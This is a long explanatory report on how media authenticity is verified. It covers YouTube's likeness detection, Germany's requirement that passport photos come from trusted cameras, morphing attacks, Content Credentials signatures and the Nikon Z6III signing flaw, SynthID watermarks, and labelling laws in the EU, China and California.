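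Since August 2026 a likeness claim can also block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can object: the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, the footage isn't altered or made with AI, or the person doesn't appear in it. YouTube hasn't disclosed how long reviews take or how many disputes succeed. This matters because officials and candidates can use the tool. If a politician claims that an embarrassing but genuine video is a deepfake, the face match can't settle the dispute, because their face matches either way.

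Coverage of voices is less complete. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in September that YouTube would also use voice to make its matches more accurate. In December, Prayoga wrote that the tool still worked only on faces and that YouTube had set no date for adding voices. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced that YouTube had begun to offer musicians a separate tool that searches for AI imitations of their singing.

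### The privacy cost of a reference

YouTube keeps the face video, legal name and template for up to three years after the person last signs in, unless they turn the tool off or delete their account. It uses the template to improve its detection models only if the person agrees. Details from the ID go into the person's Google payments profile. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool* reports that creators objected to handing over an ID. Their concern is reasonable, since leaked face videos with legal names attached would give forgers good material for deepfakes.

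YouTube has to scan every face in every new video to find one enrolled face, including the faces of children and of people who never enrolled. It says that it discards the data at once if there is no match and that it can't identify anyone who hasn't enrolled. A border gate avoids this problem because it only compares one traveller with one passport.

### Content without a reference

These methods work best for people with plenty of genuine footage, and YouTube's December change gives private individuals some protection if they enrol. A clip of a stranger is much harder to check. A journalist who receives a video of an unnamed soldier would first have to identify him and then find genuine footage of him, and using face search to do this raises the same privacy problem on a larger scale.

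An invented person has no genuine footage and can't enrol, but YouTube can deal with some of these fakes through its advertising policy. Stout explains in *Made on YouTube 2026* that the policy denies advertising income to AI characters who pose as human doctors or lawyers. It depends on what the character claims to be, not on whose face it has.

A fire, flood or explosion has no such reference either. Older photos of the place can show that a building in the video doesn't exist, but they can't show whether a real one burned down yesterday. Even when the video shows a well-known person, genuine footage of them is a reference only for that person. It can't reveal that someone changed the flag behind a president or the crowd in front of him, because his face, movements and voice remain intact.

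A genuine clip with a false caption passes all of these checks. If someone posts a minister's speech from 2019 as a reaction to today's news, the face, mannerisms and voice all match the references. YouTube may find the clip if the minister has enrolled, but its privacy rules don't allow the removal of genuine footage, and the uploader could truthfully answer a likeness claim by saying the recording was unaltered.

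## Germany's rule that passport photos must come from a trusted camera

Since 1 May 2025, Germany has accepted only photos from a trusted source for passports, identity cards and residence documents. Either the authority takes the photo, or a registered photographer takes it and sends it through a certified cloud service. Applicants can no longer bring a print or supply their own file. A state can control who takes its citizens' passport photos in this way, but nobody can go back and film a fire again under controlled conditions.

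### A law shaped by the photo trade

The government justified the rule in a 2020 bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen*, on the grounds that nobody could reliably check a photo for morphing, especially after printing and scanning. In his written evidence to parliament, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis und ausländerrechtlichen*, Busch (2020) agreed that detectors weren't ready for operational use, mainly because of their false alarms. This is still largely true for first applications, where the office has no reference photo.

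The first plan was stricter than the final law. *Laws against morphing* reported in January 2020 that the governing coalition wanted every photo taken under the supervision of the authority's staff. The photo trade objected. A chamber of commerce paper, IHK's *Pläne zur Passbildsicherheit bedrohen Fotografengeschäft*, estimated that offices would need at least 73,000 extra working hours a year. It added that photographers had been able to send photos securely since 2014 through the German email service De-Mail.

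According to the Bundestag bill, the government had considered allowing photos to be taken only at the authorities' offices, to reach the highest possible level of security, but dropped the idea because of the economic consequences for photo shops. When parliament passed the law in November 2020, Grotelüschen, a member of parliament for the governing CDU, welcomed that studios would keep an important source of income (*Gesetz macht Ausweise sicherer*, 2020).

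Busch clearly preferred photos taken at the authority. He warned that the photographers' route might leave openings for someone to introduce a morph, but he considered it an acceptable second choice. He thought it would be irresponsible to keep accepting prints.

### From the camera to the passport

At the authority, a capture device photographs the applicant, usually with staff nearby. The best-known model is PointID, made by the state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei, which also produces the passports. It records a one-second video, picks the best of up to 30 images and removes the background, as Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* describes. It also runs presentation attack detection, which checks that the camera is recording a live face and not a picture or mask. The device encrypts the photo and stores it locally, where only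 the authority can retrieve it, so the applicant never handles the file.

The photographers' route has more steps. The interior ministry outlined it in conference slides, ICAO's *Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (2025). The government added details in a reply to members of parliament, the Bundestag's *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026).

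1. The photographer registers with a cloud service and proves their identity with an eID, the electronic function of a German identity card. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies these services.
2. The photographer takes a digital photo, and software on their computer encrypts and uploads it.
3. The customer receives a printout with a Data Matrix code, a square barcode similar to a QR code.
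4. At the authority, a clerk scans the code and retrieves the photo. The cloud service must refuse access to anyone else.
5. The service deletes the photo once the authority has it, or after six months at the latest. An applicant can ask for it to stay available within those six months.

Busch had suggested that photographers digitally sign each picture, which would prove who sent it and that nobody had changed it since. The ministry says the eID login links each upload to a registered person. Either way, the protection starts only when the photographer signs or uploads the file. If the photographer has already edited the photo, or uploads a morph that a customer brought along, the certified service will still send it to the passport office.

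The clerk is then the last safeguard. Applicants still come in person to give fingerprints, so the clerk can compare the photo with the face. If the clerk suspects manipulation, the authority can take a new photo on the spot. But people are poor at spotting morphs even with a reference, and the applicant would be the accomplice, who is harder to catch than the other person in the morph.

### The attacks that remain

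In their 2025 guidance, Ngan and Grother describe three levels of protection. The strongest is attended live enrolment, in which a trusted person watches while the photo is taken. Unattended trusted capture comes second, and photos that applicants supply carry the highest risk.

Attended capture makes it very hard for an applicant to introduce a morph, so most of the remaining risk comes from staff. A bribed official could replace the photo or accept one from elsewhere. Ngan and Grother therefore recommend training and vetting staff and sending photos directly to the issuing agency. Attended capture also can't stop someone from travelling on a look-alike's genuine passport.

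Without an attendant, an applicant can try a presentation attack, such as holding a tablet showing a morph up to the camera. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared image into the software as if the camera had just taken it. A photo booth can defend against both with presentation attack detection and hardware that protects the data cryptographically. An app on the applicant's own phone is harder to defend, since the attacker controls the phone. In *The iMARS Project* (2025), Ong-de Jong of the Dutch interior ministry reports that the project advises against mobile enrolment until it is mature and secure.

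When applicants upload their own photos, an attacker needs none of these tricks. The only defence left is to detect the morph afterwards.

Germany's office cameras belong at or near the top level. Some applicants operate a terminal themselves, but staff must be able to see it at all times. A supplier told Biometric Update that many offices therefore couldn't put terminals in their lobbies and waiting areas.

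The photographers are harder to classify. Ngan and Grother count certified photographers as a form of attended capture if they work somewhere like a town hall or post office, but also list them among the less trusted methods. German studios seem closer to the less trusted group. The bill's cost estimate for registering a photographer covers proof of identity but doesn't mention training or a background check.

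About 40% of photos reach the authorities through the cloud, according to the government's reply to the Bundestag. That is roughly 5.6 million photos, since Germany issues about 14 million identity documents a year. Honest applicants' use of the office cameras does little to keep morphs out, because a fraudster can choose the weaker cloud route. Still, anyone could print a morph at home under the old rules, whereas a fraudster now needs a dishonest registered photographer or access to a registered photographer's account. Investigators who later find the morph will also have a name to start from.

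### Rollout and costs

Germany began requiring certified technology before much of it was fully certified. In June 2025, a month after the law took effect, heise online reported in *E-Passport Transfer to offer photo studios secure transfer of passport photos* that no officially certified solution for photographers was on the market. Even so, Berlin's immigration office recommended in *Digitale Fotos für Aufenthaltsdokumente* that people with appointments from 14 July use a studio or chemist that could send photos through the cloud. By June 2026, BSI had certified four software products for photographers and two cloud services.

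PointID had a certificate from the start, but BSI limited it to six months and attached conditions. heise online's *Despite criticism from business community* reports that the device passed 21 test cases and failed eight. Photos took longer than the permitted 30 seconds. The background removal left parts of the old background visible in several cases, and it altered the central area of the face, such as the eyes, or the outline of the hair.

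These are software errors rather than fraud, but a camera that changes someone's eyes makes the photo less like its owner, which could cause false alarms at the border for as long as the passport is valid. The certificate expired on 31 October 2025, and PointID continued under a provisional permit until BSI issued a new certificate on 18 February 2026, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wer macht das Foto für den Personalausweis* (2026).

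Busch had advised in 2020 that devices should need certification, and that authorities should switch them off if a supplier couldn't promptly fix a security flaw. The reported PointID faults concerned image quality and ease of use, so a shutdown might have been excessive. It would also have forced most offices to send applicants to photographers.

Distribution was slow for more ordinary reasons. Germany has about 11,000 municipalities and no central list of passport offices. The ministry estimated how many devices each place needed from the number of documents it issued, although some small offices have few applicants but many desks. The first devices arrived late and weren't good enough. A pilot in 2023 covered only eight municipalities. In its ICAO slides, the ministry put a full-scale pilot at 32 authorities, with one passport office and one immigration office in each state.

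By June 2026, about 4,950 of roughly 6,500 sites had PointID. Others use rival products. In Berlin, for example, several districts use Biometric Go, which runs on smartphones, and others use Speed Capture terminals. About 32% of all photos come from PointID and 40% arrive by cloud, which leaves about 28% from other makers' devices or from photographers who don't use the cloud.

In 2020 the government estimated that equipping nearly all offices would cost €171 million over five years. It planned to recover this through a €6 fee for each photo taken at an office, assuming that half of 57 million applicants would use the service. That plan has since changed, and in 2026 the government said that the €6 covers the offices' own work and is unrelated to Bundesdruckerei's costs.

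The fee for an identity card rose from €37 to €46 in February 2026, and the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce complains that cardholders are now subsidising PointID. The ministry says the devices play only a minor part in the increase. According to the government, €7.46 of the new fee pays for infrastructure, including the capture of biometric data. Its breakdown doesn't show how much of that goes to PointID, so the chamber's complaint is hard to confirm or dismiss.

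Studios usually charge between €10 and €30, so they struggle to compete with a €6 photo at the counter. One cloud provider also charges them €0.75 for each transfer. Passport photos bring in up to half the revenue of many photo shops, according to the chamber, so photographers may still go out of business even though the compromise kept them in the system.

Nobody knows how much fraud the scheme has prevented. Police statistics combine suspected photo manipulation with other document forgery, for a total of 87,969 cases in 2025. The government has no separate figures for morphs, so the trend in that total would be very weak evidence about morphing.

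The rule was also meant to improve photo quality, which is easier to measure than morphing. In some municipalities, up to 60% of the photos that offices had accepted failed the biometric requirements. Sharper, evenly lit photos help face recognition at the border whether or not anyone attempts a morph.

### Live enrolment elsewhere

Germany was a latecomer in Europe. Busch's 2023 slides list Norway, Sweden and Hungary as countries that had switched to live enrolment, and Finland as preparing a system in which studios sign and send the photos. A late-2025 Biometric Update report suggests that the equipment is spreading. One supplier described customers and projects in Sweden, Switzerland, Lithuania and Estonia, and another had developed terminals and smartphone software for Denmark. But vendors' accounts of their customers don't establish that a country has stopped accepting photos taken any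 other way.

European law encourages the change without requiring it. Recital 32 of EU Regulation 2019/1157, on the security of identity cards, suggests that member states "could consider" collecting the facial image "by means of live enrolment by the national authorities". A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty of its own, and a separate regulation covers passports.

Other countries still let people submit their own pictures. The United Kingdom and New Zealand accepted uploads in 2020. In March 2026 Jonathan Boyle of the University of Reading told a workshop that people renewing an identity document can often still supply their own photo. EAB's *Norwegian Biometrics Laboratory Annual Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises his talk on EINSTEIN, a European research project that combines four differential detectors to check such photos. None of the detectors performed consistently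 across morphing methods, image formats and cameras, but combining them helped in preliminary findings.

Remote applications save a trip, which matters a lot for people in large countries and citizens abroad, but they make the passport agency depend on its detectors.

### Old passports and foreign ones

If German authorities issued documents at a steady rate and every document lasted ten years, about 85% of those valid in December 2026 would date from before the new rule. That share would fall to half in 2030 and zero in 2035. The true figures are somewhat lower because some documents expire sooner and some offices already took photos themselves before 2025.

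The rule also has no effect on passports issued by other countries. The morphs that police found at Ljubljana airport, for example, were in Slovenian passports. Busch told parliament that even if every EU country adopted live enrolment, people could still arrive with morphs in passports from outside the EU. He therefore wanted Germany to keep funding research on detecting morphs at the border.

Trusted capture can make that detection easier. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use attended live enrolment. If half of all travellers carried such passports, this would roughly halve false alarms. Germany doesn't quite qualify, since many photos come from studios and most valid documents predate the rule. A gate can read a passport's nationality and expiry date, but neither shows whether an official or a photographer took the picture.

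Fingerprints offer another check on old documents. Passports in the EU contain two, and Busch thinks the only reliable way to establish that a passport belongs to one person is to compare them with the traveller's. The accomplice gives the fingerprints when applying for the passport, so the criminal's won't match, however good the morph is. Border officers didn't routinely make this comparison in 2020, but Busch suggested using it when a morph detector raises an alarm. It would clear most honest travellers who set off the alarm because their photos had aged.

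The new photos will also be useful as references, because German authorities keep each one at least until they issue the next document. From the mid-2030s, an office that renews a passport can usually compare the new photo with one that the applicant didn't supply. It could then run a differential check even on a photo from a dishonest studio, although the earlier photo may be ten years old.

### Why a closed chain can work for passports

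Suppliers had offered live enrolment in Germany since 2012, but in 2020 only about 1,000 devices were in use across some 6,115 passport and identity card authorities. Offices were used to printed photos, and one that bought a camera did little to protect the country while other offices still accepted prints. A legal duty removed that choice for all offices at once.

Germany can enforce this rule because only the state issues passports, so an applicant can't go elsewhere if an authority refuses a photo that didn't come from a trusted camera. Refusal also does little harm, because the applicant is already at the office and can have another photo taken within minutes.

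The state also knows in advance where and when a photo will be taken, so it can test a suitable camera and put it there. By October 2025 BSI had received 18 applications to certify live capture devices, from only five vendors, so it could examine each one. The photo file then goes to one kind of recipient, and nobody needs to crop it, repost it or save it in another format on the way.

News photos have few of these advantages. Some cameras can digitally sign pictures as they take them, but no single authority decides which pictures people may publish, and an editor who rejects an unsigned photo of an explosion can't ask the photographer to retake it.

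## Signed records, watermarks and labelling laws

Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras and Google's Pixel phones can sign photos using Content Credentials, according to Cult of Mac. Content Credentials is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group co-founded by Microsoft. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. Content Credentials store these facts in the file itself, in a form that other software can check. AI companies also use the standard to record that a picture is AI-generated.

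### How Content Credentials work

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same code, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. A digital signature uses a pair of long numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

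Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a signing camera, crops it on a laptop and sends it to a newspaper.

1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture.
2. The camera puts the hash into a manifest, a block of data that also holds statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model.
3. The camera signs the manifest with its private key and attaches a certificate. The certificate contains the public key, and a certificate authority confirms in it whose key it is.
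4. After the crop, the editing program adds a second manifest, which records the edit and has a hash of the cropped picture. The program signs this manifest with its own key and keeps the camera's manifest in the file as part of the history.
5. The newspaper's software checks the latest manifest. In the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the signature comes first, followed by the time-stamp, whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, the statements and the earlier manifests. Finally the software calculates the picture's hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

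heise's *Photo news* compares these certificates to the ones behind the padlock in a web browser. A browser accepts a site's certificate because it comes from an authority on the browser's own list, and software that checks photos needs a similar list. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a fake, so a signature from someone who isn't on the list is worth very little.

Ordinary metadata, such as the date and settings that cameras write into each photo, has no such protection, and anyone can easily change it. If someone alters a signed photo in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the hashes stop matching and the check fails. If the program drops the manifest, or someone takes a screenshot, the resulting file has no record to check.

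### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this manifest, and that nobody has changed the manifest or the picture since. If the certificate comes from a trusted authority, it also shows who the key belongs to, which is usually a company. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, explains that the signature comes from the hardware or software vendor, and would let photographers add proof of their own identity. Without it, Nikon's signature gives an editor evidence about the camera but not about who was holding it. Some photographers will prefer to stay anonymous, for instance those working under a hostile government.

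The signature doesn't prove that the statements in the manifest are true or that the picture shows a real event. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a January 2026 report by Microsoft researchers, trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A passport with a morphed photo has the same weakness, because its data is authentic but the photo is false.

A camera can also sign a misleading picture when its software has no fault. If someone photographs an AI-generated image on a good monitor, the camera correctly records that it took the picture, and the signature can't reveal the trick. Germany's passport terminals check for this trick, called a presentation attack.

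### The Nikon that signed a picture it hadn't taken

In 2025 Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera through a firmware update. Nikon said the camera was its first product with the Authenticity Service, which it aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their work. Adam Horshack, who owned two of the cameras, soon got one of them to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

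Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes Horshack's demonstration. He used the camera that couldn't sign to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then used the signing camera's multiple exposure mode to combine that picture with a blank one taken with the lens cap on. The result looked exactly like the first picture, and the camera signed it. The online checker run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, accepted the signature. Horshack later got a signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image rather than a photograph of a screen or print.

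Nikon suspended the service on 5 September 2025 without describing the fault, PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. It then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

These steps didn't stop false pictures from passing verification. The suspension only kept new users from installing certificates. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that a camera with a certificate went on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Revocation should have invalidated those signatures, but the online checkers didn't look up whether a certificate had been revoked, although the standard allows for this check. Nikon didn't control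 the checkers. heise expected a full solution to need another firmware update.

The camera's software signed data that its sensor hadn't just captured, using a valid key, so the forgery didn't require breaking the cryptography. One careless feature therefore undermined every signature from that model. Revoking all the certificates also makes genuine photos doubtful, because they carry the same certificates as the forgeries. The damage was limited because the service was new. If the flaw had been found after five years, news agencies might have had to stop relying on the signatures in much of their archives.

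Makers can reduce this risk by moving the signing closer to the sensor. *Media Integrity and Authentication* concludes that an ordinary offline camera can't give high-confidence results and recommends secure enclaves, protected parts of the hardware that the owner can't tamper with. C2PA now runs a conformance programme that assigns security levels to signing certificates. Developers of checking tools could therefore choose to show whether a signature came from a well-protected device.

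Apple has built a different system for its iPhone 18 Pro models. In a September press release, Apple (2026) says that the main camera's sensor signs the pixels in a Reference mode. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into an image that nobody can alter, and the Photos app shows it next to the user's own version. This gives viewers a reference, as a border gate's live picture does, so they can see what an edit changed. The system should also prevent tricks like Horshack's, since later software can't sign a different picture, but it can't prevent someone from photographing a screen.

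Few photos will have such a reference for some time, because the feature is opt-in and needs the new sensor. At launch it was unavailable in China, and iPhones in the EU could display reference images but not capture them. According to Cult of Mac, the system apparently isn't based on C2PA, so a newsroom may have to support both.

### Do the records survive posting?

9to5Mac reported that more than 500 companies had joined the C2PA initiative by August 2026. Besides Nikon's Z6III, cameras that support the standard include the Leica M11-P and Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II. The Pixel 10 was the first phone to add Content Credentials in its built-in camera app. In May 2026, Google announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 would soon sign video too. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its generated images since 2024 and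 later added them to Sora videos.

A record in the file helps only if it reaches the viewer. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can remove or break the record. Most people see pictures on social media, where these steps are routine.

In 2025 The Washington Post tested whether platforms keep such a record. Its reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file named OpenAI as the issuer of its Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. None kept the data or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any sign of where the video came from.

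Indicator, an online publication, ran a larger test that autumn, publishing 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. When Indicator repeated the test in 2026, it posted more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

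The Post looked for the signed record, while Indicator counted labels. The two measures can differ because a platform can read a record, show a label and then delete the record. If a viewer downloads the picture from that platform and posts it elsewhere, the file they post has no signed record.

Indicator also gave the platforms an easy test, because the tools came from large companies that have promised to mark their output, and nobody had tried to hide that the content was AI-generated. Some failures began with the tools. Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its own generator, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The device used to upload a file also affected whether it got a label.

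Platforms have for some time promised more labelling than they deliver. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok planned to read Content Credentials to automatically label AI-generated content from other companies' tools, but two years later TikTok labelled a third of Indicator's items. Labels for genuine footage are at an earlier stage. PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reported that YouTube had introduced a "Captured with a camera" note, which appears only if the creator used certain cameras, apps or software. Google said in May 2026 that Instagram would start labelling photos and videos that come from a camera with Content Credentials.

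### A mark in the picture itself

A watermark is a signal that a generator places in the content for a matching detector to find. Unlike a manifest, it is part of the pixels or sound, so it can survive a screenshot. The most widely used is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images.

SynthID adds its mark after the generator has finished the picture. A neural network called the encoder changes the pixels very slightly, and a second network, the decoder, judges whether a picture contains the mark. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimise the average of

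loss(g(t(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(t(x)), unmarked), provided that d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

*x* is a picture and *t* is a random alteration such as cropping, compression or a photo filter. The first term penalises the pair of networks if the decoder misses the mark after the alteration, and the second if it reports a mark in an unmarked picture. The distance *d* measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark easier for the decoder to detect but more visible to people.

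The mark can also carry a short message, which Google can use to tell its models or services apart. The longer the message, the harder it is to keep the mark both invisible and robust. Black-and-white photos, logos and smooth gradients are especially difficult to mark. To check invisibility during development, team members viewed the original and marked versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, since guessing would give 50%.

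A watermark deliberately adds a difference between generated and genuine pictures for the detector to find. It can keep the total variation distance in the bound by Sadasivan and colleagues large, however realistic generated pictures become.

Gowal and colleagues compared their method with other watermarks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 wrongly flagged pictures in every million unmarked ones. Most tests of morph detectors report results at 1%, a rate ten times higher. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, missed the fewest marked pictures on average after a range of alterations, and its marks were the least visible. These are the developer's own results, and they don't cover the version used in Google's products.

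By May 2026 Google had put its SynthID watermark in more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. NVIDIA uses it for video from its Cosmos models, and Google says the South Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs have adopted it too. OpenAI added it to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and extended its work on provenance to text in the EU in October. Google first opened its detector to journalists and has now opened it to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

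Apple is the latest company to adopt SynthID. IT之家's *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026), a Chinese report on Apple's support document of 5 November, lists the tools that add the watermark from iOS 27.2. They include Image Playground, which generates pictures, and the Photos app's Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing tools. A real photo therefore gets the watermark if its owner edits it with one of these tools.

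As more phones do this, a positive result will be weaker evidence that a photo is fake. A genuine photo of a protest with a litter bin edited out could carry the same mark as a photo of an invented protest. The detector would be right that AI was used in both, but a reader who took the mark to mean "fake" would be wrong about the first.

Skilled attackers can remove watermarks or forge them, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible.

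### Generators that add no mark

Forgers can avoid watermarks by using a generator that doesn't add them. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. A person running such a model can leave out SynthID, which is a separate step after generation, and no agreement among large companies covers that person's pictures.

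How much you can infer from a missing watermark depends on who made the images. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 images in an ordinary feed are AI-generated, and 210 of those have a readable watermark. Of the 790 images without one, 90 are AI-generated, or 11%. Finding no watermark is useful here because it lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated from 30% to 11%.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 suspicious images and 300 are AI-generated, but the forgers chose their tools carefully, so only 30 have a readable watermark. Of the other 970 images, 270 are AI-generated. Finding no watermark therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated only slightly, from 30% to 28%. For this reason, OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict on a picture if it finds neither a watermark nor a signed record.

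What remains for these pictures is the kind of detector that judges an item alone, with all its trouble on unseen generators.

### What the laws require

Governments have begun to require marks and labels. The table lists the main duties in the EU, China and California.

| Where | Who has the duty | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generative AI systems new to the market | Mark output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 |
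| EU | Providers of systems already on the market by then | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| EU | Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Label them clearly | 2 August 2026 |
| China | AI services and online platforms | Add visible and hidden labels, and check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 |
| California | Providers of generative AI systems | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one, and provide a public detection tool | August 2026 |
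| California | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it and show it to users | January 2027 |
| California | Sites that host AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the disclosures | January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they record | January 2028 |

The EU's duties come from Article 50 of its AI Act, which requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, set the later date for existing systems, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. That date, 2 December 2026, passed too recently for anyone to have measured how many companies comply.

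A code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). It has one section for companies that provide AI systems and another for those that use them to publish, according to Reed Smith. Slaughter and May explains that the code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommended ones and "may" for optional ones. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says that the final text drops some of the first draft's prescriptions but gives more detail on technical requirements and labels.

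China moved earlier, with rules on "deep synthesis" that required labels on content that might mislead the public and banned people from removing them. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require a visible or audible label where the content could confuse people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms have to check uploads for the hidden label. They label an item as AI-generated if they find one, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI-generated if there is neither but the platform finds traces of generation. The "suspected" label relies on the platform's detectors, so genuine posts will sometimes get it.

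California's AI Transparency Act extends furthest along the route from camera to viewer. Its duty on hosting sites also covers open-weight models, which people usually download from such sites. That duty doesn't affect copies people already have, and it applies only to sites within the state's jurisdiction. The 2028 duty for cameras and phones requires only an option to add provenance data, so many photos from new devices may still have none.

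### Can the methods deliver what the laws ask?

Under the California law, disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. *Media Integrity and Authentication* argues that current technology cannot make them that durable. Beginners can remove visible marks, and sophisticated attackers can remove the best hidden ones. The report also predicts that advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, will be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint is a code that stays similar when a picture changes slightly, so a company can use it to look up a suspect picture in a database of known ones.

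The report mainly proposes linking the methods. A company that generates a picture on its own servers would sign a manifest, store a copy of it and put an ID number in the watermark. If a platform later strips the manifest, software can read the ID and retrieve the stored copy. By default, a checking tool would show the public only a valid manifest, whether found in the file or retrieved this way. Investigators could also see weaker evidence, such as a similar fingerprint. The report describes fingerprints as too unreliable for high-confidence results because different pictures can have matching ones.

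Showing less evidence means some AI-generated pictures will pass without a warning, but a wrong label can do more harm than no label. The report describes "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo could use an AI tool to change a patch of sky and repost it, and an honest platform would label the photo as AI-edited. The report therefore recommends that checkers show where each edit is in the picture and, if possible, a thumbnail of the earlier version.

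It also warns that California's rule for platforms may backfire. Platforms must show provenance data that follows any widely adopted specification, which could include old metadata formats that anyone can edit. A forger could then write "taken with a Canon camera" into a fake, and the platform would show that claim to viewers.

Microsoft has an interest in the standard it helped create, which makes its researchers' emphasis on the limits more credible. The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether Microsoft will follow the recommendations itself. Some security researchers are more critical of C2PA and argue that nobody should rely on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

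Other critics blame the companies more than the technology. David Evan Harris, who helped write the California law, told Indicator that its results showed the platforms' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn, who runs the International Press Telecommunications Council, an industry standards body, said that platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow if they wanted to.

Each explanation fits different pictures. Nobody had tampered with the files in Indicator's test, so better software and legal pressure should fix most of those failures, as the improvement between the two audits suggests. Fixing them would help viewers recognise the large amount of AI content that people post without meaning to deceive. It would do little about a forger who uses a model that doesn't mark its output, because the platform would have no mark to read.

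### What a missing record means

Germany can exclude passport photos that lack a signed record because nearly all honest applicants can get a trusted photo. Few photographers outside the passport office have a camera that signs its images, so the same rule would exclude many genuine photos elsewhere.

Let *p* be the share of the photos an editor receives that are genuine, and *s* the share of those genuine photos that have a valid signature. If fakes never have one, the chance that an unsigned photo is genuine is p(1 − s) / (1 − ps). The table uses *p* = 0.7.

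| Genuine photos with a signature | Chance that an unsigned photo is genuine |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% |
| 50% | 53.8% |
| 90% | 18.9% |
| 99% | 2.3% |

If 1% of genuine photos are signed, a missing signature hardly changes the editor's estimate of whether a photo is genuine. Even if 90% were signed, almost one in five unsigned photos would be genuine, and an editor who rejected them all would lose real evidence. Those genuine photos would often come from people who have old or cheap phones, or who turned signing off for their own safety.

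The share will rise slowly because no authority can refuse unsigned photos for everyone. If a newspaper rejects an unsigned video of a collapsing bridge, a competitor or a social media user can still publish it. Each company also decides for itself which signers to trust and what to show. After the Nikon case, the checkers kept accepting certificates that their issuer had withdrawn.

Old files are a bigger obstacle than old passports, because photographs don't expire and people will go on using the billions that nobody signed. An archive can add Content Credentials to an old photo, since the standard allows anyone to sign a file later, but the signature proves only that the archive vouches for the file as it was when signed. If someone had altered the photo before it reached the archive, the archive would have signed the altered version.

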